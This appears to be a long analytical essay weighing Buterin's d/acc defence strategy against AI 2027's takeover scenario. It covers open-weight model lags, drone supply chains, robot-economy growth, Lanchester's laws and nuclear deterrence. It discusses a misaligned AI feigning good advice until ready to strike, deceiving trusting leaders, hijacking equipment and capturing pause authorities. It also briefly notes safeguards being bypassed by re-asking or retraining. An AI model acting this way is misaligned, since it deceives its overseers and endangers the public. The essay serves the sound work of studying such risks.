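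A good record is also weaker evidence of alignment than it seems. Suppose a president thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that her AI is misaligned. If a misaligned AI would advise her as well as an aligned one until it was ready to strike, a thousand good recommendations should leave her estimate at 20 per cent. If a misaligned AI had a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing itself with each recommendation, her estimate should fall to about 8 per cent. In practice, she would probably stop worrying long before the thousandth recommendation.

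Governments could guard against this by making defence depend less on whether leaders feel threatened, just as companies hire outside auditors even when they trust their accountants. A parliament could fix its spending on filters and air defence several years ahead and require an election before any cut. If Buterin is right that everything important would happen within one election cycle, an AI could not get such a rule repealed in time. Leaders who trusted the AI might still declare an emergency and suspend the rule, so someone else would have to hold the power to suspend it.

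## Whether defence technology can reach many parties

After a parliament votes to keep spending on air defence, the country still has to obtain the equipment. That requires AI models, chips to run them, designs, components, factories, money and trained people, and a shortage of any one can delay the rest. Some of these, such as designs, can be sent across the world in hours, while others, such as factories, take years to build up.

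| Ingredient | Who controls it now | How easily it spreads |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | American companies have the strongest; Chinese companies release most of the best open-weight ones | Within hours if the weights are public, otherwise only on the owner's terms |
| Computing power | Mostly the United States and China | Slowly, because chips are scarce and need a lot of electricity |
| Designs | Companies, armies and open-source groups | Almost instantly after publication |
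| Components | China for motors, magnets and batteries, Taiwan for advanced chips | Easily in peacetime, but a supplier can stop selling |
| Factories | Private companies, in a few industrial regions | Months for a drone workshop, years for a chip plant |
| Money | Mainly national governments | When voters or courts force the issue |
| Trained people | AI companies, armies and arms makers | Slowly by training, faster when staff change jobs |

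In *d/acc*, Buterin proposes that if an AI hijacks someone's equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm, the victims should be able to sue the equipment's owner. A waterworks, for example, would then have a strong reason to pay for security beforehand. But a small town that lost such a case might go bankrupt, so poorer places would need grants for security as well as the threat of lawsuits.

### How far behind the public models are

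Nobody can take back an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. That makes it the most dependable AI a small country can get, but not the strongest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap, measured on an index that combines many tests, was similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

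The lag seems to be longer for hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, but in long attacks on simulated networks it only matched one released almost seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a lag of about a year, based on 2025 data.

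How much a lag matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every T months, a model that is L months ahead can complete tasks that are

2^(L/T)

times as long. The table shows this ratio for three speeds of progress.

| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 4 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
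| 6 months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 11 | 128 |
| 12 months | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

AISI estimates that the length of hacking task an AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which is close to the first column. At that speed, if the attacker's AI can do 40 hours of expert work unaided, defenders who are four months behind have one that can do about 20. If AI took over AI research and the task length began to double monthly, defenders four months behind would have an AI that could do only two and a half hours of work. The ratio is only a rough guide to the danger, because an AI that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as good at breaking into a power station.

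The published lags may also be too small. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn a four-month lag into nearly eight. AISI also measures from one release to another, but companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of an internal research model. If a company kept such a model to itself for three months, defenders with a public model four months behind its released ones would be seven months behind the company.

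Followers may also depend on the leader more than the numbers show. Developers can improve a model cheaply by distillation, training it on the answers of a stronger one. The Decoder raised this as a possible explanation for the uneven abilities of Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model at hacking when AISI and its American counterpart tested it. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on a test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, while the leading American models averaged about 76 per cent. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that it never managed the most severe kind of attack in 41 attempts, while the best closed models averaged 20 successes. If open-weight developers are relying on distillation, a leading AI could widen its lead just by no longer answering their questions.

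Parties that have a model also need the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. That would fill the memory of about five of the largest AI chips, in a server costing several hundred thousand dollars, which a city could afford but a household could not. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year. Buterin's guardian on a citizen's own device might therefore be 12 months behind the AI trying to manipulate her, a ratio of 8 at the present pace.

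### When access depends on someone else

Closed models are stronger, but their owners and their owners' governments decide who may use them. When Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos Preview, for example, most cities could benefit only indirectly, as those companies repaired widely used software. Publishing repairs can also help attackers, because it reveals where the flaws are. According to an October 2026 report summarized by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

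Governments can restrict access much more abruptly. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones and switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government departments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. The department did authorize release to specific trusted partners, according to the title of a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown that Woodward and Rogoyski cite.

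Any allied city that used one of those models to direct its interceptor drones would have lost its air defence that day. The American government apparently wanted to keep dangerous hacking abilities away from foreigners, which is a reasonable aim, but an AI that controlled the department could issue the same directive for a different reason. Cities that rely on a foreign model should therefore keep an open-weight one installed, even if it is several months behind, and practise switching to it.

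Computing power is harder to keep in reserve. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. An attacker that controlled both countries' AI, as Consensus-1 does, would have roughly nine times as much as the rest of the world combined. Woodward and Rogoyski also say that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. At that rate, a country that could just afford to keep up today would need 8 to 43 times the budget in three years.

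They conclude that most countries cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace but can control where models run, what data they can access and who governs them. They recommend combining guaranteed access to foreign models with open-weight backups, computing power shared among neighbours, and ordinary security work that needs no frontier AI. This seems right for defence too, because running a model on a few important problems takes far less computing power than training one. At advertised prices, an attempt on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, so testing 500 city networks of similar size once each would cost about $23,000, though attackers pay the same prices.

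### Drones made from imported parts

Many parties can learn to make weapons quickly, as they did in Ukraine. The country had a handful of drone makers before the Russian invasion of 2022 and several hundred by 2025, some of which began in garages and workshops. Small drones suit this kind of growth because they use parts from hobby aircraft and consumer electronics, and soldiers can tell a maker within days what went wrong. A city with a few engineers could plausibly assemble its own interceptors.

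But most of those makers have relied on China for motors, batteries, cameras and flight controllers, the small circuit boards that keep a drone stable. This creates a risk of common-cause failure, since hundreds of independent workshops would all stop building drones if China stopped selling them parts. China has already restricted exports of some drone parts. In October 2024, it imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which then had to ration batteries to one per drone.

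Ukrainian companies have responded by making more parts at home. In March 2025, one of them, Vyriy, delivered 1,000 small attack drones that it said were built entirely from Ukrainian components. But parts made in Ukraine can still depend on China. Drone motors, for example, need strong permanent magnets, and China makes about nine-tenths of the world's supply.

A stockpile of motors would let a country keep making interceptor drones for a while without imports. Most interceptors have four motors, so delivering 950 a day, Ukraine's rate in December 2025, takes 3,800 motors a day. Six months at that rate would require almost 700,000 in storage. Motors take up little room and do not spoil, whereas batteries lose capacity with age. The harder problem is that new designs may need different motors. Ukraine's switch to faster interceptors would have caused difficulty for anyone who had stockpiled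 motors for the old model.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin expects a robot economy to solve much of this, because new manufacturing techniques would let communities make far more of what they need without global supply chains. This is plausible for air filters, nets and drone frames, but much less so for advanced chips, which need some of the most complicated machinery in the world, and for magnets, which need ores that most places don't have. Even if local factories became possible, somebody would have to build and program the first ones, and in *AI 2027*'s race ending the AIs with that expertise serve the attacker.

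### Whether a six-month lead decides the matter

Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly AI and its company could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack, such as a plague, and install them quickly enough. But he doubts such a rival would exist, because he expects the leading companies to absorb or crush their competitors. He also fears that even a surviving rival would lose if it were six months behind, because the stronger AI might think of a strategy the weaker one had missed or find a way to sabotage its defences.

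He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier throughout the period of fastest progress, and if at least one of them had a trustworthy AI. He thinks the second is unlikely. Making an AI trustworthy takes extra time and money, which researchers call an "alignment tax", and he expects this to set a careful company back by more than three months. The company with the safest AI would then be too far behind to protect anyone.

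Davidson's answer was that a six-month delay "seems fine", because rolling out physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take several years. Attackers cannot think a robot army into existence. If they need A months to prepare, and defenders start L months later and need D months, the defenders are ready in time when

L + D < A

In *AI 2027*, about two and a half years pass between the arrival of Agent-5 and the attack, so defenders six months behind would have just under two years to install their defences. But if robots cut the attacker's preparation to a year, those defenders would have only six months. If they needed nine, the attacker would win.

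How large A is depends on the weapon. Davidson's point is strong for a robot army, which requires mines, factories and power stations. A pathogen requires only a laboratory and a way to release it, while the defence against it requires equipment in nearly every home, bus and school. A cyberattack requires no construction. The same six months might therefore hardly matter in an arms race but be decisive in a cyber conflict.

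However, L can also be negative, because a government could start preparing some defences years before the attacker exists. Box-fan filters, nets, backup generators and trained repair crews do not need any AI. For defences like these, when the government starts matters much more than how far the defenders' AI lags behind. Kokotajlo's objection is strongest for defences that nobody can design until AI is much better than it is now, such as protection against mosquito-sized drones.

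Events up to autumn 2026 give some support to both sides on mergers. Woodward and Rogoyski list four American developers of frontier models, and cite the claim in a leaked 2023 Google memo that the leading companies had "no moat", meaning nothing to stop others from catching up. But they also describe these companies as carrying levels of debt that few other industries would tolerate. If investors lost patience, the survivors might buy the rest cheaply. A merger may not be necessary, since the June directive showed that a government can cut off most of the world from the strongest models while their makers remain separate.

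Davidson concluded from Buterin's argument that if the defence can hold against a somewhat stronger attacker, a world in which only one company learns to make its AI trustworthy is much safer than it looks. Merging all AI development into a single project would also be a mistake, because it might merge the trustworthy company into an untrustworthy one. These conclusions follow only if the trustworthy company has enough computing power and political support to protect everyone else.

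### The scenario nobody has written

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write an alternative to *AI 2027*, which would have to answer such questions. He asked for a page on defensive technologies that people could start developing now, a page on where events would depart from the original story, and up to three pages on what followed, ending in about 2035. The last part would have to explain either how the misaligned AIs failed to take over even though company and political leaders trusted them, or why those leaders never trusted them. Kokotajlo later gave the same challenge to Davidson, who thought that people might make deals with some of the AIs.

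Asking for a story with dates is a fair test, because it makes it hard to assume that a defence will just appear. The writer would have to decide who pays for the filters in 2027, which company trains the loyal AI and whose chips it runs on, and explain why Agent-5 does not stop it. But a well-told story can still be unlikely, and *AI 2027* has the same weakness.

A d/acc scenario from Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, covers some of the same ground. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after interviewing experts, including Buterin, and it runs to 2035. Foresight's announcement describes a future in which decentralized technologies drive progress in science, governance and infrastructure. One example is a neighbourhood power network with solar panels and batteries, which earns money by serving the national grid and can disconnect in an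 emergency. Another is local shipping-container farms that provide a minimum supply of food.

These would help a city survive a siege or a cyberattack, but they would not stop a robot army. The announcement does not mention armed defence. Foresight chose the scenario as an alternative to futures with short timelines and centralized control, whereas Kokotajlo's challenge starts from both. The scenario therefore does not address his question of how people could defeat an enemy that already has their leaders' trust.

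The infrastructure would not reach everyone either. Petrini and Erkers expect "resilience inequality", where rich communities can afford several days of backup power and poor ones still depend on the grid. A reader who commented on the announcement found that prediction reasonable but doubted some of the technology, because batteries are still far too expensive to store days' worth of electricity and growing food under artificial light wastes a lot of energy.

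### Buterin's case for spreading technology

Whether a short lag between the best closed models and public ones helps defenders depends on the attacker. If the lag were two months instead of six, defenders would be better able to resist Consensus-1 but would have less time to prepare for a ransomware gang using public models.

Buterin worries more about the strongest actor. In *My response to AI 2027*, he argues that an "open source bad" mentality becomes riskier if defence is feasible, because spreading technology maintains a balance of power. He also supports Public AI, a movement to build AI as publicly accessible infrastructure, so that the people who run essential services can adopt new abilities quickly. But he does not think open development is enough to make accelerating frontier AI good. Kokotajlo agrees with him about open source and about the danger of assuming that one dominant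 AI is the only way to safety.

In "Balance of Power", an essay from December 2025, Buterin goes further and argues that governments should force technology to spread. He points to policies that already do this, such as the European Union's rule that phones must use a common charger, and bans on non-compete agreements. Such bans let employees take what they know to another company. Copyleft licences have a similar effect in software, because anyone who builds on a copyleft program and distributes the result must share its code. He also suggests taxing products more heavily the more proprietary they are, with no tax on technology that a company shares with the world.

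Such measures would spread designs and skills, which are hard to buy with money alone. They would probably work slowly. The charger rule, for example, took effect in December 2024, 15 years after phone makers first agreed to a voluntary standard. A tax would also have little influence on a company that expected its AI to be worth more than the rest of the economy, and none on an AI planning to seize the economy.

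### The objection that the same tools arm attackers

Anyone who can download a model can also remove its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people can do this by retraining the model on harmful examples. Retraining was hardly necessary for the models in AISI's July tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, the testers just asked again. A developer can ban a criminal from a closed model, watch for attacks and withdraw the model, but it permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights.

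Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This is an excellent example for supporters of open models, because a fairly small organisation used a weaker, public AI against a leading company's more capable one, much as Buterin hopes. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that the systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, called this overstated, noting that a hospital cannot change as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can switch tactics in a week.

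Both could be right about different defenders. Hugging Face employs AI engineers who could use a model during an attack, but a hospital that downloaded the same model would have nobody to run it. Public models therefore first help organisations that can run them, and few of Buterin's local authorities could.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats whether to publish a model's weights as a decision to make separately for each model. Publishing some models' weights could enable serious misuse, while withholding others could concentrate a great deal of power. A sensible test is to retrain a model for harmful purposes before release and measure how dangerous it becomes. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly recommends tying each release to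 concrete safety criteria and delaying it if the model fails to meet them.

Delaying the release of models that fail such a test, however, deprives defenders of the ones they most need against a very strong attacker. One answer is to give these models to hospitals, power companies and foreign governments under supervision, and publish the weights only after these organisations have had time to repair their systems. But someone would have to decide who counted as a defender. If one national government decided, it could cut off a city it disliked, or an allied country, as easily as it cut off Anthropic's users in June. A panel drawn from several countries would be safer against this kind of abuse, but it would take longer to reach decisions.

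### Threats that armour cannot stop

Kokotajlo's comparison with murder suggests that some dangers require stopping the offender, however widely a society spreads protection. Buterin partly accepts this, because he wants a way to pause AI development in an emergency. *d/acc* describes one method, in which every industrial AI chip would contain a small trusted component that shut the chip down unless it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would work for all devices or none, so nobody could exempt a favoured party's devices.

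Buterin's proposed pause would stop a company's misaligned AI if all of the AI's hardware contained the required component. It would also stop the AI directing a city's interceptor drones, unless the city ran it on consumer chips, which Buterin would exempt. Any one of the three bodies could cause a pause by withholding its signature, so an attacker that had secretly built its own chips could capture one body and shut down the defenders' data centres. Defenders would need enough exempt computing power to keep essential services running through a pause.

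Armies are an even bigger problem. Buterin considers militaries and their close partners the most likely source of a catastrophe, and expects governments to exempt them from safety rules by default. A pause that covered cities and companies but not armies would leave the most dangerous actors further ahead. He insists a treaty must not allow this exemption, but doesn't explain how other countries would make a nuclear power comply.

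Kokotajlo wants international regulation of AI development and thinks it could work even if attackers generally have the advantage. He compared the result to the UN Security Council, which is powerful without being a dictator. Noah Weinberger, a politics student who replied to him, objected that each of the council's five permanent members can veto a binding resolution, and that two of them are the leading competitors in AI. Weinberger thought agreements among middle powers, such as Canada and the European Union, were more likely. Such agreements could help members share defences but would not restrain the American and Chinese companies that train the strongest models.

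### Which technologies to spread first

A government can treat defensive technologies differently depending on how much worse off defenders would be if an attacker had them too. Armed drones are more dangerous by this measure than air filters, because an attacker can use drones to kill defenders who also have them, while an attacker's air filter does not make anyone else's less effective.

| Technology | How it could help an attacker |
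|---|---|
| Air filters, masks and nets | Hardly at all, except by protecting the attacker's own people |
| Proof checkers | Hardly at all, except by securing the attacker's own computers |
| Pathogen sequencing | Slightly, by showing which pathogens would escape detection |
| Local vaccine production | Somewhat, because some of the equipment and skills could help make pathogens |
| AI that finds software flaws | A great deal, until owners install the repairs |
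| Interceptor drones | Considerably, because a crew can aim one at a vehicle or a person |
| Armed attack drones | As much as they help anyone |

Even the safest technologies could give an attacker some help. A junta with good filters and masks would have less to fear from releasing a plague, but the plague would also achieve less because everyone else would have them too. Governments can therefore publish designs for this equipment and subsidize it with little worry, without knowing who the attacker will be.

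Armed drones are at the opposite extreme. The physicist Anthony Aguirre estimated that AI could cut the cost of killing one person in a war to under $400. Founders Pledge, a charity that researches where donors can do the most good, revisited his estimate and judged that Ukraine's drones had almost reached that cost. At $400 per death, an attacker could kill 20,000 people with the $8 million that would buy a city 2,000 interceptors. If every town owned attack drones, a small group could become dangerous by capturing a single depot.

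Interceptor drones are the most difficult case. A city needs them, because nets alone cannot hold off a raid, but they can also be used to attack. A designer could make them less useful for attack by having them ram drones instead of carrying a warhead, and by programming them not to fly close to the ground. Somebody with time and an open-source copy of the software could remove the altitude restriction. A country might reasonably publish the designs of its air filters, sell interceptors only to authorities that keep them locked up, and leave long-range attack drones to the national army, although this would give up part of the balance of power that Buterin wants to preserve.

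## Whether an unhacked defender can still lose the war

A country could give its cities filters, proof checkers and interceptor drones and still face an enemy that makes far more weapons. This is Kokotajlo's main objection to Buterin. In his example, an unhacked France would have to beat Consensus-1's military, a huge force of robots and drones built in the United States and China. Those are by far the world's largest economies, and in the scenario they are in an industrial explosion, with AI and robots building factories and robots that then build still more.

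France would start far behind even without an industrial explosion. In 2025, the American and Chinese economies together were about 15 times the size of France's. A coalition of every other country would be much better placed, since the United States and China produce only a little over two-fifths of the world's output. Kokotajlo's example therefore understates the defenders' chances if they join forces, but it is fair for a country that has to fight alone.

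### How fast robots could build robots

Labour limits how fast economies grow today. A car company that doubles its factories also needs about twice as many workers, which it can't manufacture. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that AI able to do human cognitive work would remove this limit, because it could also control robots. If a $30,000 robot working around the clock replaced a worker paid $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in six weeks. People now consume about four-fifths of an economy's output, but most of it could then go into building more machines.

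Binder estimated the resulting growth from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. A fully automated economy that used the same production methods could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If it reinvested only half its output, that output would double every 20 months.

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar similarly estimate that robot factories using today's physical technology could replicate themselves about once a year. They expect growth to speed up after that, with the number of robots probably doubling one to five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled after three doublings of the number of robots, the first eightfold increase would take three years and the next would take 18 months. The robot economy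 in *AI 2027* starts growing at about the same speed and reaches a million new robots a month during 2028.

The early part of this growth is the most doubtful. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) considers what would happen if demand for robots suddenly soared at the end of 2027. The table shows its estimates of yearly production three years later.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Lower estimate for end of 2030 | Higher estimate for end of 2030 |
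|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drone | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

A million robots a month is 12 million a year, so the scenario exceeds the higher estimate for humanoids and does so at least two years sooner. The comparison is inexact because the scenario's robots need not all be humanoids. Denain and Rivière also assumed that people would run the factories, and left out robots building robots, which would speed up later growth.

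They are cautious partly because factories take time to build and parts are limited. A new robot factory takes at least 6 to 9 months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West, although an American car plant can switch products in 6 to 10 months. Humanoids also need precision gearboxes, called reducers, at their joints, and the world makes only enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think reducer output could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand soared.

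Raw materials seem less of a problem. Mining makes up only about 1 per cent of the automated economy in Binder's calculations, so even large increases in its cost would barely slow growth. Oil is the exception, since cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold.

Energy is a more serious limit. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double at first and another two to double again. Without fossil fuels, he thinks the whole economy would take closer to two years than one to double. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* objected that solar-powered factories could not double as fast as the essay suggests, because of the energy needed to build them. Suppose a solar panel takes T years to generate the energy used to make it, and a share s of all energy goes into making more panels. Capacity then doubles in about 0.69 × T/s years. If T is one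 year, capacity doubles in about eight months when all the energy goes into panels, but in about two years when two-thirds of it goes into robots, mines and weapons.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that such growth was plausible but did not warrant high confidence. That still seems right. A yearly doubling is a reasonable guess for a mature robot economy, but the attack in *AI 2027* comes only about two years after the special economic zones open. Binder himself expects total production to take several years to double at first, because the world has few autonomous robots and too few machine tools to make more.

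Defenders could also grow faster than usual in an emergency. According to Denain and Rivière, American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, doubling about every eight months. Car factories that switched to making weapons contributed to this kind of growth, and France also has car factories it could convert.

### Lanchester's square and linear laws

How much an advantage in numbers is worth depends on how the two sides fight. During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester described two simple cases. In both, A is the number of attackers, D is the number of defenders, a measures how quickly each attacker destroys defenders, and b measures how quickly each defender destroys attackers.

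Suppose every weapon can aim at any enemy and picks a new target after each hit. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

dA/dt = −bD and dD/dt = −aA

These equations imply that aA² − bD² stays constant throughout the battle, so the sides are evenly matched when aA² = bD². This result is called the square law. If the defenders are outnumbered r to 1, they need weapons r² times as effective as the attackers' to be evenly matched.

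Now suppose that both sides fire blindly into an area, so that a more crowded force also suffers more hits:

dA/dt = −bAD and dD/dt = −aAD

In this case aA − bD stays the same, and outnumbered defenders need weapons only r times as effective. This is the linear law.

Suppose 400 robots attack 100 equally good ones. Under the square law, the attackers win with about 387 robots left (√(400² − 100²)). They lose only 13 because they quickly destroy the robots that are shooting at them. Under the linear law, they lose one robot for each one they destroy and finish with 300.

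The next table applies both laws to an arms race in which the two sides start with equal forces, the attacker's force doubles every year, and the defender's doubles every two years.

| Years | Attacker's force | Defender's force | Ratio | Effectiveness needed (square law) | Effectiveness needed (linear law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 to 1 | 4 times | 2 times |
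| 4 | 16 | 4 | 4 to 1 | 16 times | 4 times |
| 6 | 64 | 8 | 8 to 1 | 64 times | 8 times |

An attacker can also reach 4 to 1 without growing faster than the defender. Binder points out that if both economies double every year, a two-year head start gives the attacker four times the defender's production. If France faced 15 times its own resources on the first day, it would need weapons 225 times as effective to match its attacker under the square law.

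The square law applies to robots with guns and good sensors on open ground, where all of them can shoot at once. The linear law applies to artillery fired at hidden troops, and to fights in which weapons meet one at a time. It also applies to interceptor drones, since each destroys at most one attacking drone and is itself lost. A defender whose interceptors cost a tenth as much as the drones they stop can therefore withstand an attacker who spends nearly ten times as much, as long as the interceptors keep working. But better sensors would probably turn more blind fire into aimed fire, which would help whichever side had more robots.

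Real battles fit these laws only roughly. In 1954, the analyst J. H. Engel found that the square law closely matched American losses on Iwo Jima in 1945. The Japanese fought from bunkers and tunnels, and Engel estimated that each one inflicted losses about five times as fast as each American. But around 73,000 Americans landed against 21,500 Japanese, so each defender would have needed to be almost 12 times as effective to match them under the square law. The Japanese lost the island and nearly all their men. Later studies of Kursk and the Ardennes found that neither law fitted the daily losses well.

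### Terrain, fortification and distance

Fortification makes each defender harder to hit, which lowers a. If bunkers cut the attackers' hits to a quarter, defenders outnumbered 4 to 1 under the square law need weapons 4 times as effective instead of 16. By an old military rule of thumb, an attacker needs about three times as many troops as the defender to break through a prepared position. Under the square law, this means the position makes each defender about nine times as effective. In the table's arms race, the attacker passes 3 to 1 after a little over three years.

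Terrain can stop an attacker from using all its robots at once. Suppose the 400 robots have to come through a mountain pass in four groups of 100, and the defenders can fight each group separately. The defenders then face 4 × 100² instead of 400², so weapons 4 times as effective are enough, the same as under the linear law. Distance has a similar effect. An attacker that outnumbers the defenders 4 to 1 has no numerical advantage at the front if it can carry and supply only a quarter of its army across an ocean.

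By the same arithmetic, Buterin's localized authorities would be weaker if they fought separately. Suppose ten cities each keep 10 of the 100 defending robots, and the attacker sends all 400 of its robots against one city after another. The cities would then need weapons 160 times as effective as the attacker's, compared with 16 times if they fought together. Under the linear law, dividing the force makes no difference. Separate command makes a coup harder, but to survive an invasion, the cities would also need agreements to combine their forces quickly. A coalition of countries would have the same problem on a larger scale.

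The political scientist James Fearon is more hopeful about defence. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he guesses that AI will favour defenders in conventional war once more than one state has it. Attackers have to cross open ground, so better surveillance and targeting should expose attackers more than defenders. Defenders could also use much more sophisticated mines. He adds that an idea for a better weapon is of little use until there are factories to make it and an army has learned to use it.

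These are good reasons to expect an invasion to be slow and costly. But in Kokotajlo's example, the attacker has better AI and a larger army, so its weapons would probably be better too. Nearly all of the defenders' sixteenfold advantage would have to come from the ground they fight on.

### What resistance to hacking buys

An attacker that can hack its enemy's robots needs fewer of its own. Suppose each side has 100. If the attacker disables 20 of the defenders' robots, the remaining 80 must each be about 1.6 times as effective as the attacker's to hold out under the square law. If it turns those 20 against their owners, it has 120 against 80, and the defenders' robots must each be 2.25 times as effective. If it takes over all 100, the defenders have no robots left to fight with. If the defenders' software is secure, the attacker has to build all the robots it needs to win.

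Building an army also takes time and is hard to hide. Satellites can photograph new factories, power stations and ports long before the factories ship any robots, whereas a hacker can prepare an attack in secret. But warning helps only people willing to act on it. In *AI 2027*, both governments watch the robot factories grow and approve of them.

The war in Ukraine suggests that hacking alone does little to defeat a defender who can improvise. About an hour before the invasion in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukraine's armed forces relied on. The army kept fighting, and replacement Starlink satellite equipment began to arrive within days. In December 2023, hackers wiped much of the network of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and cut off some 24 million customers. The front did not collapse during the week or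 so the company took to restore full service.

Physical attacks did far more lasting damage to Ukraine's power grid than hacking did. In the first two years of the war, Russia occupied, destroyed or damaged about half of the country's electricity-generating capacity. When hackers cut off power in 2015, it was back in about six hours. An engineer can reinstall software in a day, but a replacement for a large transformer can take more than a year to arrive.

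Ukraine is an imperfect guide to a war against superintelligent AI. It had dealt with Russian hackers for eight years before the invasion and had help from Western governments and technology companies, which Consensus-1 would control or attack at the same time. Fearon thinks an AI that could fix all its own side's flaws while disabling the enemy's communications might greatly help conventional forces, at least for a short time, but he does not know whether this is realistic. He also notes that if both sides suspect hidden break-ins, neither can be sure that a complicated operation will work, so both could be more reluctant to start one.

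### Whether nuclear weapons would save France

France is an awkward example for Kokotajlo's argument, because it does not have to win on the battlefield. In 2025, it had about 290 nuclear warheads, and it keeps at least one of its four missile submarines at sea. These submarines give it a second-strike capability, meaning it can retaliate after an enemy has attacked it.

Fearon argues that well-protected nuclear weapons make economic size much less important. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an American invasion very unlikely. Without them, it would need a powerful ally to be safe. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country fighting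 for its survival can accept a very high risk. He therefore concludes that even enormous growth from AI would not let one country conquer another with well-protected nuclear weapons.

Others expect AI to overturn this. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine". It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that the AI leader's military advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He imagined robot factories making thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also accepts that superintelligence could produce a "wonder weapon" able to disable an enemy's command systems.

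The table separates the main threats to a second strike, with possible answers to them.

| Threat | Type | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked or forged launch orders | Digital | Networks with no outside connection, and codes on paper |
| Interference with missiles in flight | Digital | Programming the missiles beforehand, so that they need no later signal |
| Finding submarines and mobile launchers | Physical | More launchers, more hiding places and decoys |
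| Missile defence | Physical | Missiles that change course, or delivery by another route |
| Officers whom the attacker bribes, threatens or deceives | Human | Approval by several people |

Resistance to hacking addresses only digital threats, which may be the easiest to survive. Fearon expects any loss of communications to be temporary, so an attacker that blocked France's launch orders would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications were restored. He has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he thinks the country would then probably have several worse problems than nuclear weapons.

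To destroy all the weapons, an attacker has to find them all. Fearon doubts that an attacker using AI could ever be confident of success, since thousands of untested steps would have to go right on the first attempt and the defender could keep adding decoys. Edward Geist, a nuclear-policy researcher whom Fearon cites, argues that no computer could combine the sensor data. A small arsenal, however, gives an attacker fewer chances to fail. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each submarine and the attempts are independent, it has a 60 per cent chance of sinking a whole fleet of ten, compared with 95 per cent for a single French submarine. But if one new sensor made every submarine visible, a larger fleet would offer little more protection than a small one.

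Missile defence depends heavily on manufacturing, so explosive industrial growth could matter more than hacking. Suppose a surviving submarine fires 16 missiles with six warheads each. If interceptors independently stop each warhead 99 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of the 96 gets through is 62 per cent. With a 99.9 per cent interception rate, that chance falls to 9 per cent.

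Fearon replies that a country facing near-perfect missile defence could deliver its nuclear bombs in other ways. It could smuggle small ones into enemy cities, as gangs smuggle drugs, or release underwater drones near ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defences. Such measures would make deterrence harder to defeat, but Fearon acknowledges that they could bring new risks. Thieves might find a hidden bomb, for example, or a fault might set one off.

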